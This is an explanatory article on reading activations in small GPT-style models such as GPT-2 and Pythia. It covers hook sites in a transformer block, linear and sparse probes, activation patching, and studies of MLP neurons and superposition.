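# Where to read a small GPT-style model: early MLP expansion layers, middle-layer MLPs and the residual stream

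## The points in a transformer block where activations can be read

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Like most language models since, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of identically structured blocks, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per token. The numbers that the network computes between text and prediction are its activations. Researchers have learned much of what they know about the inside of such models by recording activations and searching them for information about grammar, sentiment or subject matter. GPT-2 small is a common test case because it is free to download and runs on a laptop. Its distilled version, a six-block model trained to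 imitate it, and the smaller Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI are common test cases for the same reasons.

Recording activations requires choosing a depth and a site. Depth is the number of the block, from 0 to 11 in GPT-2 small. Layers 0–3 are early, 4–7 middle and 8–11 late. The site is the point inside the block where activations are read. Their effects are easy to confuse. For example, a classifier might recognise the topic of a text better from the output of block 6 than from the wide hidden layer inside block 1. The difference might come from five more blocks of computation or from the change of site, and this comparison cannot separate them.

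A common rule of thumb is that early layers carry syntax and tone, while middle layers carry topic. This rule covers only depth and doesn't specify where within a block to read activations.

### One token's path through a block

A token enters a block as a vector of 768 numbers, `r_pre`. At block 0 this vector is the sum of a learned embedding for the token and another for its position. The block then computes six things in order:

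```
a      = Attention(LN1(r_pre))
r_mid  = r_pre + a
h_pre  = LN2(r_mid) · W_in + b_in      (768 → 3,072 numbers)
h_post = GELU(h_pre)
m      = h_post · W_out + b_out        (3,072 → 768 numbers)
r_post = r_mid + m
```

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the same steps more compactly by leaving out the layer norms (LN) and the bias terms `b`, both of which GPT-2 has. The vectors `r_pre`, `r_mid` and `r_post` are the values of one running vector, the residual stream, at three points. Attention adds its result to this vector, and then the MLP (the block's small two-layer network) adds its own.

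Layer norm takes a copy of the residual stream, subtracts the mean μ of its 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants γ and β: LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ)/σ + β. Before the learned rescaling, the vector always has length √768, about 27.7, whatever its original length. Layer norm doesn't change the residual stream itself, so a recording of the stream includes the vector's original length, which the attention and MLP modules never receive.

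Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per block. Each head scores the current token only against itself and the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of linear projections of those tokens' vectors. The outputs of the 12 heads sum to `a`.

The MLP works on each token separately. Its first linear map, the expansion layer, computes 3,072 weighted sums of the token's 768 normalised numbers. The GELU function then transforms each sum individually. The exact function is GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but GPT-2 uses a close approximation based on tanh, as Modular's tutorial *Feed-forward network (MLP)* explains. Large positive values stay almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996), and large negative ones become nearly zero (−3 becomes −0.004). A second linear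 map brings the 3,072 numbers back to 768.

Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. Its input direction is one column of `W_in`, and its output direction is one row of `W_out`. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output direction by that neuron's activation, sums the results and adds the bias.

### Addresses in Hugging Face and TransformerLens

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a named point in the network to record or change the values that pass through it. Hugging Face's transformers library contains the standard implementation of GPT-2, and TransformerLens wraps such models for interpretability work. In the table, `i` is the block number.

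| Site | Numbers per token | Hugging Face | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | 768 | input of `h[i]` | `blocks.i.hook_resid_pre` |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | 768 | input of `h[i].ln_2` | `blocks.i.hook_resid_mid` |
| Expansion layer before GELU | 3,072 | output of `h[i].mlp.c_fc` | `blocks.i.mlp.hook_pre` |
| Expansion layer after GELU | 3,072 | output of `h[i].mlp.act`, or input of `h[i].mlp.c_proj` | `blocks.i.mlp.hook_post` |
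| MLP output | 768 | output of `h[i].mlp.c_proj` | `blocks.i.hook_mlp_out` |
| Residual stream leaving the block | 768 | output of `h[i]` | `blocks.i.hook_resid_post` |

The hook in the third row, on `mlp.c_fc`, returns values from before the GELU, not the final neuron activations. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* computes `h = self.act(self.c_fc(x))`, so `c_fc` is only the linear map. To get the activations after the GELU, researchers can hook `mlp.act` or record the input of `mlp.c_proj`. The second option is safer because PyTorch attaches hooks only to modules, and some releases of the Hugging Face library store the activation function as an ordinary function. TransformerLens names the two points separately. In its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mlp module*, `hook_pre` is the output of the first linear map and `hook_post` is the input to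 the second.

Activations look quite different before and after the GELU. In *LLM breakdown 6/6*, mikexcohen recorded the MLP at four stages in GPT-2 medium, whose MLPs expand 1,024 numbers to 4,096. The input clustered tightly around zero. The expansion spread the values out and shifted them towards the negative side, and after the GELU most of them sat just below zero. A pre-GELU recording therefore consists largely of negative numbers whose exact size is mostly lost to the rest of the network. For example, values of −3 and −6 are far apart in a `c_fc` recording but practically identical after the GELU.

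There is also an algebraic reason to care. Say a linear classifier weights the 3,072 pre-GELU values by a vector v. Its score is

h_pre · v = LN2(r_mid) · (W_in v) + b_in · v,

and W_in v is just a vector of 768 weights. Every linear classifier on the output of `c_fc` is therefore equivalent to some linear classifier on the normalised residual stream that feeds it. Accuracies can still differ in practice, since training on limited data may favour one set of coordinates, but the widening by itself gives a linear classifier no new information. Only the GELU can make something linearly readable that was not so before.

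According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the names in the table belong to the older interface; the newer default calls the residual stream after block 5 `blocks.5.hook_out`, and a compatibility mode restores the old names. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* equates `hook_resid_mid` with the output of the attention module, whereas TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* places it at the input of the second layer norm. The second description is right for GPT-2, because the attention module returns only `a`, and the block adds `a` to the residual stream on the next line of code.

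Pythia models have no midpoint in the residual stream between attention and the MLP. Both modules take `r_pre` as input, and the block adds both outputs to it: `r_post = r_pre + a + m`. The MLP at layer 5 of Pythia, unlike the one at layer 5 of GPT-2, therefore does not receive the attention output of its own block.

### What the sites hold by construction

Writing the additions out in full gives the content of the residual stream after block l:

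r_post(l) = embedding + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)].

After block 5, the residual stream is the sum of 13 vectors: the embedding, six attention outputs and six MLP outputs, including block 5's own MLP output, m(5). The same finding therefore means different things in the stream and in m(5). If a researcher can read a text's topic from the stream after block 5, the information might have come from any of the 13 vectors, including the embedding. If the topic can be read from m(5), the MLP of block 5 produced a vector that depends on topic, though it may only have repeated information from its input. If the topic is missing from m(5), it may still be in the stream because an earlier block added it.

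The sites also differ in whether their individual coordinates are likely to be meaningful. A basis is privileged if the architecture makes its axes special. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two linear maps, f(x) = xW₁W₂. Rotating the hidden vector by any orthogonal matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next map leaves the output unchanged, because xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂, so no set of hidden axes is special. Applying a function such as GELU to each coordinate between the maps removes this freedom, because rotating before the GELU changes the output. This encourages meaningful features to align with single neurons during training. The residual stream has no such element-wise nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect any one of its 768 coordinates to be meaningful, and researchers look for directions in it instead.

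A privileged basis makes readable neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The main complication is superposition, the proposal that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most features are absent from most texts, the network can give each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction with only a little interference. Features would then share neurons, so one neuron would respond to several unrelated things. How much this happens in real MLPs has to be measured.

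### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from recorded activations. If it does well on new text, the activations at that depth and site contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show that the model uses the property, as Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) stress in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers.

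Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this in GPT-2 small. In the clean prompt Mary hands someone a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "John"; in the corrupted prompt John hands it over. The score for "John" minus the score for "Mary" is 4.276 in the clean run and −2.738 in the corrupted one. The notebook patches `hook_resid_pre` at each layer and token in turn and rescales the effect as (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted), so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. In the earlier layers, patching has an effect only at the giver's name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information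 to the last token, and after that patching the last token restores the answer. The result also depends on which activation is patched, because a patch to the residual stream replaces everything accumulated at that token, while a patch to an MLP output replaces only that MLP's contribution.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers can train on activations recorded at any site in the table. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which often holds tens of thousands of directions for a 768-number site. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number or strength of the active directions. If superposition is real, the dictionary may recover features that no single neuron represents.

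### The layer studies of BERT behind the rule of thumb

The idea that a network's earlier layers handle grammar and its later ones handle meaning is older than GPT-2. Its best-known evidence comes from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words. Two groups probed BERT layer by layer in 2019.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, ran eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. For one measure, they trained a probe on the embedding alone, then on the embedding plus layer 1, then on layers up to 2, and so on, and recorded the gain Δ(ℓ) from each added layer. A task's "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains, Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ). A task that gained six points at layer 1 and two at layer 5 would have an expected layer of (1·6 + 5·2)/8 = 2. Parts of speech had the lowest expected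 layer, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran its processing steps in roughly this order, which is the "classical pipeline" of the paper's title.

Tenney and colleagues found syntactic information concentrated in a few layers, but semantic information spread over nearly the whole network. The largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1–7, but a probe with access to all layers learned weights that were concentrated on layers 9–20. They attributed the early gains to easy examples that can be solved with shallow statistics.

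Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed the 12-layer version with ten sentence-level tasks and summarised the result as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. One of the two studies behind "syntax early" therefore placed syntax in the middle, and its scores support that. Probes were most accurate on sentence length at layer 3 (96.2%), on the top-level structure of the sentence at layer 7 (84.1%) and on detecting swapped neighbouring words at layer 9 (87.0%). Only the grouping of words into phrases was clearest at the very bottom. The scores give less support to "semantics at the top". Detection of an out-of-place noun or verb peaked at layer 12, but two of the five tasks the paper classes as semantic, identifying whether the subject and the object are singular or plural, peaked at layers 6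 and 7.

None of these 18 tasks measures sentiment, register or topic. The two studies therefore provide no evidence for the "tone early, topic in the middle" half of the rule, whatever they establish about syntax.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) cast doubt on this order in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They reproduced Tenney's results, then sorted the examples by how many tokens of context each one requires. Within every length range, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than the labelling of names, but long dependencies had a higher expected layer than short names. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, had already found that even part-of-speech information is spread over different parts of the network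 in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT.

Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads in both directions, so its vector for a word can draw on words that come after it. This affects how the word's representation can change with depth. In Tenney's example "china today blacked out a cnn interview", BERT's lower layers treat "today" as a date, and its higher layers reinterpret "china today" as the name of a broadcaster. GPT-2 could not make that correction at the word "today" in any layer, because it cannot attend to the later words "blacked out". This difference is easy to miss in the literature because so much of it covers BERT, which with its variants supplies 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected.

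Newer work on GPT-style models gives the rule mixed support. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) studied the lengths and angles of token vectors without using probes. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, function words such as "the" and "was" stood out as a group because tokens pointing in a similar direction to theirs tended to have short vectors. This suggests that early layers are sensitive to grammar. In BERT, however, deleting strong vectors from the late layers damaged sentiment classification but not part-of-speech tagging, which conflicts with the rule's claim that tone is handled early.

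Exact layer numbers carry over between models even less well. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), the best layer for reading semantic roles is at 92% of the depth of GPT-2 small and 33% of the depth of Pythia-160M, although both models have 12 layers and use 768 numbers per token.

The BERT studies also varied only the depth at which they read activations. Tenney and Jawahar recorded the vector that leaves each layer, BERT's nearest equivalent to `hook_resid_post`, and neither group recorded activations inside the MLPs. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against reading syntax or tone from an early expansion layer in particular.

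## A direct test of expansion-layer directions in GPT-2

In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) tested whether the weights of the expansion layer are a better guide to grammatical information in GPT-2 than the alternatives. Kearney tested directions, which are lists of weights with one weight for each number in an activation vector. The dot product of a direction and a token's activation vector gives that token a single score. A good direction for plural nouns gives plural nouns higher scores than other tokens.

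Kearney compared six sets of directions. The counts below are for GPT-2 small.

| Set | Where the directions come from | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion directions | Columns of `W_in`, the neurons' input directions | 3,072 |
| Projection directions | Rows of `W_out`, the neurons' output directions | 3,072 |
| Singular vectors of `W_in` | Perpendicular axes that summarise the expansion weights | 768 |
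| Singular vectors of `W_out` | The same for the projection weights | 768 |
| Raw coordinates | The individual numbers of the activation vector | 768 |
| Singular vectors of the activations | Perpendicular axes that summarise the recorded vectors | 768 |

The test covered 12 concepts, including repeated tokens, four parts of speech or word forms, membership in a noun phrase and three grammatical roles. None concerned tone or topic. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that have it and 5,000 that lack it from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, and matched the two groups for token identity and position where possible. Kearney used half of the tokens for training and half for testing, and chose for each direction the cutoff that best separated the two groups in the training half. The result for each set of directions is the test accuracy of its single best direction,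 where guessing would give 0.50.

Kearney applied the directions to the embedding and to four vectors in every block: the attention output `a`, the residual stream after attention `r_mid`, the MLP output `m` and the residual stream after the MLP `r_post`. It's unclear which model produced the results, because Kearney names GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, but the tables list only 12, as many as GPT-2 small has. Layer 5 is an early layer and layer 11 a middle one if the tables cover the first half of GPT-2 medium, but if the model is GPT-2 small, layer 5 is a middle layer and layer 11 is the last.

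### Accuracy by layer and concept

The table gives accuracies for the embedding and for the residual stream after attention in three layers.

| Concept | Embedding, expansion | Layer 1, expansion | Layer 5, expansion | Layer 11, expansion | Layer 5, projection | Layer 5, raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Plural noun | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
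| Past-tense verb | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Adjective | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Adverb | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| In a noun phrase | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Direct object | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Root of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Noun subject | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

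Expansion directions were the best set, or tied for best, on 11 of the 12 concepts after attention in layer 5. Their lead over the raw coordinates was widest for repeated tokens. A token's embedding cannot show whether the token has occurred before, so accuracy at the embedding is at chance. By layer 1, a single expansion direction identified repeats with 94% accuracy, while the best raw coordinate in the stream after attention reached at most 63% at any layer.

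The fall from 0.94 to 0.63 at layer 11 is harder to interpret because Kearney used each layer's own expansion weights. Information about repetition may have faded, or it may still be present but no longer lie along any single neuron's input direction. The raw coordinates, which are the same set at every layer, show no such fall, but their scores were too low throughout to distinguish between these explanations.

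Word-level grammar needed hardly any computation. One direction in the embedding, before any block had run, separated plural nouns from other tokens with 91% accuracy. Concepts that depend on the rest of the sentence peaked later. In the residual stream, noun phrases reached 0.88 at layer 2, direct objects 0.75 at layer 3 and sentence roots 0.69 at layer 4. This roughly matches the order Tenney and colleagues found in BERT and fits "syntax early", but the accuracies for grammatical roles are low, and noun subjects never got above 0.66. These are also yes-or-no labels for single tokens, which are much easier to predict than the whole sentence structures that parse-tree probes are trained to recover.

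The separate scores for `a` and `m` help locate where information enters the stream. For direct objects, the best expansion direction scored 0.73 on the attention output of layer 2 and 0.74 on that of layer 3. No set of directions scored above 0.57 on the MLP outputs of those layers. Attention therefore seems to add most of the stream's information about direct objects at this depth.

Projection directions sometimes scored higher than expansion directions, most clearly on the output of the first MLP, where they scored 0.91 for plural nouns, compared with 0.71 for expansion directions. This isn't surprising, since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its projection directions plus a bias.

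### Two sets of directions in one vector

Kearney concluded that expansion-layer activations provide the best linear basis for these concepts. But the experiment recorded vectors at residual-stream width and multiplied them by MLP weights, and never recorded the activations themselves.

For the stream after attention, the result resembles a neuron's pre-GELU value, although Kearney doesn't describe the layer norm or the bias as part of the calculation. For the other vectors, the result doesn't correspond to anything the model computes. For example, block 5 never multiplies its own `r_post` by its expansion weights, because that vector exists only after the block's MLP has run. None of the scores comes from the post-GELU activations.

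Both the 0.94 and the 0.62 for repeated tokens at layer 5 therefore describe the same residual-stream vector. The 0.62 measures how well the stream's individual coordinates line up with repetition, not how much information about repetition the stream contains. Raw coordinates are a weak baseline because the residual stream has no privileged basis, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out.

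### Choosing the best of many directions

The expansion set also had four times as many candidates as the raw coordinates, which could help it both by luck and by coverage.

Luck could have inflated the winning direction's score only if Kearney picked that direction by its test accuracy. Kearney set the cutoff on the training half, but the thesis doesn't specify which half was used to pick the direction. On 5,000 test tokens, the accuracy of a useless direction varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/5,000), or about 0.007. The best of 768 independent useless directions would score about 0.522, and the best of 3,072 about 0.525. A lucky gain of 2 to 3 points could matter for the noun-subject scores, but it could not explain a gap of 32 points.

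Coverage means that a larger set is more likely to include a direction close to the ideal one. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages exactly 1/d. Wang (2026) proves a more general form of this result in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. With d = 768, a typical cosine is about 0.036. The largest cosine with the ideal direction, ignoring sign, is about 0.12 among 768 random directions and 0.13 among 3,072.

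We can convert these cosines to accuracies by assuming that tokens with and without a concept form two round clouds of equal spread, and that the ideal direction separates them with 99% accuracy. A direction with cosine c to the ideal one then has accuracy Φ(2.33c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of 768 random directions would reach about 61%, and the best of 3,072 about 62%. Reaching 94% would require a cosine of about 0.67. Real activations don't form round clouds, but in this simple case, having four times as many random candidates raises the best accuracy by about one percentage point.

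Two of Kearney's own comparisons also suggest that the number of directions alone doesn't explain the result. The projection set was as large as the expansion set and scored 0.87 for repeated tokens at layer 5. The singular vectors of `W_in` come from the same weights as the expansion directions and scored 0.62. So the input directions of individual neurons do seem to be special.

The experiment lacks a control with random directions, ideally random mixtures of the expansion directions. Training may have pointed the expansion weights towards the parts of the stream that vary most, and mixtures would keep that advantage without preserving the individual neurons' directions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this kind of control when they looked for matching neurons in separately trained copies of GPT-2, comparing each neuron with both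 another model's neurons and random mixtures of them.

### Why a full linear probe gains nothing from the expansion

Kearney's ranking doesn't apply to a linear probe that can weight every number in the activation vector, as linear probes usually can. By the earlier derivation for `c_fc`, a probe with weights v on the pre-GELU values is equivalent to a probe with weights u = W_in v on the normalised residual stream. If the 768 rows of `W_in` are linearly independent, every u equals W_in v for some v, so the two sites allow exactly the same linear classifiers.

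The equivalence is exact only for the normalised stream. Layer norm divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation σ, so a fixed cutoff on the normalised stream corresponds to a cutoff that varies with σ on the raw stream. A linear probe on the raw `r_mid` can therefore do slightly better or worse.

A small example shows why single directions can differ even when full probes cannot. The stream has two coordinates, x and y, and there are four tokens. One neuron in the expansion layer computes x + y.

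| Token | x | y | Neuron: x + y | Has the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| D | −3 | 1 | −2 | No |

A cutoff on x or y alone classifies at most three of the four tokens correctly. A cutoff at zero on the neuron classifies all four correctly, as does a probe that gives x and y each a weight of 1. The neuron contains no new information, but it has already computed the useful sum. Sparse probes, which can use only a few coordinates, can benefit in the same way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applied such probes to MLP neurons.

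The GELU can make a concept detectable by a linear probe when no linear probe could find it in the GELU's input. Suppose a concept is present when x is 2 or −2 and absent when x is 0. No single cutoff on x separates these cases. If one neuron computes x and another computes −x, their sum is always zero before the GELU. After the GELU, the sum is about 1.91 when x is 2 or −2 and zero when x is 0, so a linear probe on the two neurons can separate the cases.

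The GELU matters less for one neuron and one cutoff. It is increasing above zero, so any positive cutoff before the GELU has an equivalent after it that splits the tokens identically. A negative cutoff may have no equivalent. For example, the GELU turns −0.3 into −0.115 and −1.5 into −0.100, which reverses their order and leaves them only 0.015 apart. Kearney's procedure allowed cutoffs at any value, so some of its best expansion directions might do worse if read after the GELU.

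Negative values can still matter to the rest of the network, though. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) finds that language models rely on differences among the negative inputs of a small group of neurons to handle syntax.

More recent work makes a stronger case for reading individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders. This does not mean that a full probe will find more in the expansion layer than in the residual stream.

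### Neurons that erase or preserve what they read

Kearney also examined how neurons pass information to one another. If one neuron's output direction closely matches the input direction of a neuron in a later block, the later neuron can read what the earlier one writes. Kearney computed the cosine for every pair of output and input directions in GPT-2 medium and in GPT-J, a much larger model, and expected the best matches to be in the next few layers.

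For most layers, the best matches were in the same layer instead. Many neurons had an output direction similar or opposite to their own input direction. Kearney called the first kind "preserve" neurons, because they strengthen what they read, and the second kind "erase" neurons, because they subtract it. Many projection directions are therefore close to an expansion direction or its opposite, which may partly explain why projection directions came second in the concept test.

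There are also links between layers. Wang compared output directions with input directions in later blocks of GPT-2 small and found 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. These are still only about 0.02% of the roughly 620 million pairs.

To see how erase and preserve neurons behave on text, Kearney ran the model on the Brown corpus and examined a few from layer 1, which seemed to have the highest share of both. Adding an erase neuron's output narrowed the spread of values along its input direction and moved them closer to zero, while adding a preserve neuron's output widened the spread. Kearney then compared the whole MLP's output along each input direction with the incoming value. Without the preserve neuron, the correlation between the two vanished or turned negative, so other neurons were pushing the value in the opposite direction.

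Kearney suggested that the model manages its residual stream like a limited memory, clearing what it no longer needs and protecting the rest from interference. The measurements fit this idea but don't establish it. They cover only a few neurons, and Kearney did not test whether removing those neurons changed the model's predictions. Shrinking a value along one direction also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since other directions may hold it too. The idea was not new. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that some MLP neurons have strongly opposed input and output weights, and that these neurons might delete information from the stream, perhaps only under certain conditions.

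The GELU limits what an erase neuron can remove. Suppose the neuron has no bias and writes −0.8 times its input direction. Ignoring layer norm, an incoming value of 2 gives an activation of about 1.95 and shrinks to 0.44. An incoming value of −2 gives almost no activation and stays near −2. But with a bias of 4, the neuron is active in both cases, and the difference between the two values shrinks from 4 to about 0.8. An erase neuron that is nearly always active can therefore remove most of the variation along a direction, but it also adds a constant shift.

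This might explain a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues reported as a mystery. In their versions of GPT-2 small and medium and in Pythia-160M, almost all of the most frequently active neurons had nearly opposite input and output weights, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network.

The pattern looks different in newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, whose neurons each have two input directions rather than one. Neurons that strengthen what they read dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that subtract it.

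In GPT-2, a high-scoring neuron in an early expansion layer may thus read a feature that the same block then removes. Comparing `r_mid` with `r_post` along that neuron's input direction would show whether this happens. The block mostly did not remove the feature for repeated tokens. At layer 5, the best expansion direction scored 0.94 before the MLP and 0.92 after it.

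## Early and middle MLP neurons compared by sparse probing

A sparse probe uses at most k neurons, which places it between Kearney's single directions and a full linear probe. Researchers vary k to see how many neurons a feature needs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), Wes Gurnee and five co-authors applied this method to the MLPs of seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters (6 layers and 12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (32 layers and 524,288 neurons). They recorded activations after the GELU, at `hook_post`.

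The team tested more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten categories: parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms, plain-text properties such as capital letters, compound words, parts of LaTeX documents, natural languages, programming languages, sources of text and facts about people. It did not test sentiment or register, so the study provides no evidence about where a model handles tone.

### How a k-sparse probe selects neurons

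A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Trying every set of k neurons quickly becomes impractical as k grows, since the 2,048 neurons in one Pythia-70M MLP form about 1.4 billion sets of three. The team therefore ranked each layer's neurons by how much their average activation differed between examples with and without the feature, and kept at most the top 1,024.

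It then compared several ways of choosing k neurons from this shortlist. The simplest keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Another trains a probe on the whole shortlist with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, then keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best possible set, but it could handle only 50 candidates and often hit a one-minute time limit. For each method, the team trained a new classifier on the chosen neurons and scored it on held-out text.

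The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and recall R is the share of true cases it finds. Suppose 2,000 examples have a feature, and a probe flags all of them plus 500 others. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89.

The table gives average scores across models and features, using the best layer for each combination.

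| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights under an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

A single well-chosen neuron scores about 0.83, and adding seven more raises the score by only 0.06 to 0.09. The selection method makes little difference to the score, although the simplest method took 0.3 seconds and optimal sparse probing took 53 seconds. But eight random neurons reach 0.755. Many of these features evidently affect neurons throughout a layer, so a moderately good score doesn't show that the chosen neurons are dedicated to the feature.

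A high score at k = 1 means that one neuron tracks the feature closely in the test data. A low score at k = 1 that rises with k is ambiguous. The feature may be in superposition, represented by several neurons that also represent other features, or it may be a composite of simpler features that each have their own neuron. A model could represent "athlete" with separate neurons for baseball, basketball and hockey players, or "living female footballer" with neurons for "living", "female" and "football". Researchers can recognise the first kind of composite because only one sport neuron is active for each athlete, but this check fails for the second kind, where all three neurons are active together.

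### Word combinations in the early layers

"Social security" is two tokens, but it means something that neither word means alone. The researchers chose 21 such compounds. For each, they collected 2,000 short texts ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The probes read only the last token.

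For every compound, the team found individual neurons that separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responds to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would think the neuron detected a German word fragment. This problem could not show up in the probing data, because every negative example shared a word with the compound.

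Several neurons that each respond to many phrases can still identify one phrase together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for 1,000 other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a cutoff of 2 isolates the phrase. The researchers found three real neurons in one layer that behave much like this. Each fires for many other things, but their summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. This works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at any given token, so two phrases never activate the same neurons at once.

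The team also tested random mixtures of neurons as a control, which Kearney's experiment lacked. In layers 1–4 of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons identified compounds better than the 50 best random mixtures. Individual neurons are therefore meaningful units even in layers where few respond to just one thing.

A separate argument for early superposition comes from the weights. Suppose n mutually exclusive features share two dimensions of the residual stream, as n evenly spaced directions of length α. A neuron should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the neighbouring ones. If its input weights equal its feature's direction, its bias is b and the activation function simply sets negative values to zero, this requires

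α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0.

The solution is α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α². With 8 features, α is 1.85 and b is −2.41. With 100 features, α is 22.5 and b is −506. Fitting more features into the same space therefore requires larger input weights and more negative biases. The team found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

The pattern of large weights and strongly negative biases is weaker evidence than the compound-word experiment. The construction gives each feature its own neuron, so it shows features crowding the residual stream rather than sharing neurons. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same pattern in GPT-2 among neurons that seem to respond to only one thing, so the pattern alone can't distinguish shared neurons from dedicated ones.

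### Context neurons in the middle layers

Some features, such as language or source, apply to a whole passage. To find neurons that respond to them, the team averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes on the averages. The data covered nine European languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, including patents, medical abstracts and Wikipedia.

The researchers found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active almost only in one context. For example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B responds to the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword. Other neurons respond to French or to US patents.

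Averaging makes it easier for a single neuron to score well. If a neuron's activation were a fifth of a standard deviation higher on French text, the best cutoff would classify a single token correctly only about 54% of the time. Averaging over 512 independent tokens would raise this to about 99%. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain is smaller. The team also plotted activations token by token for the neurons it highlighted, which shows that their apparent selectivity isn't caused by averaging. But the probe scores for context features still benefited from averaging, unlike those for compound words, so the gap between early and middle layers partly reflects the difference in test procedures.

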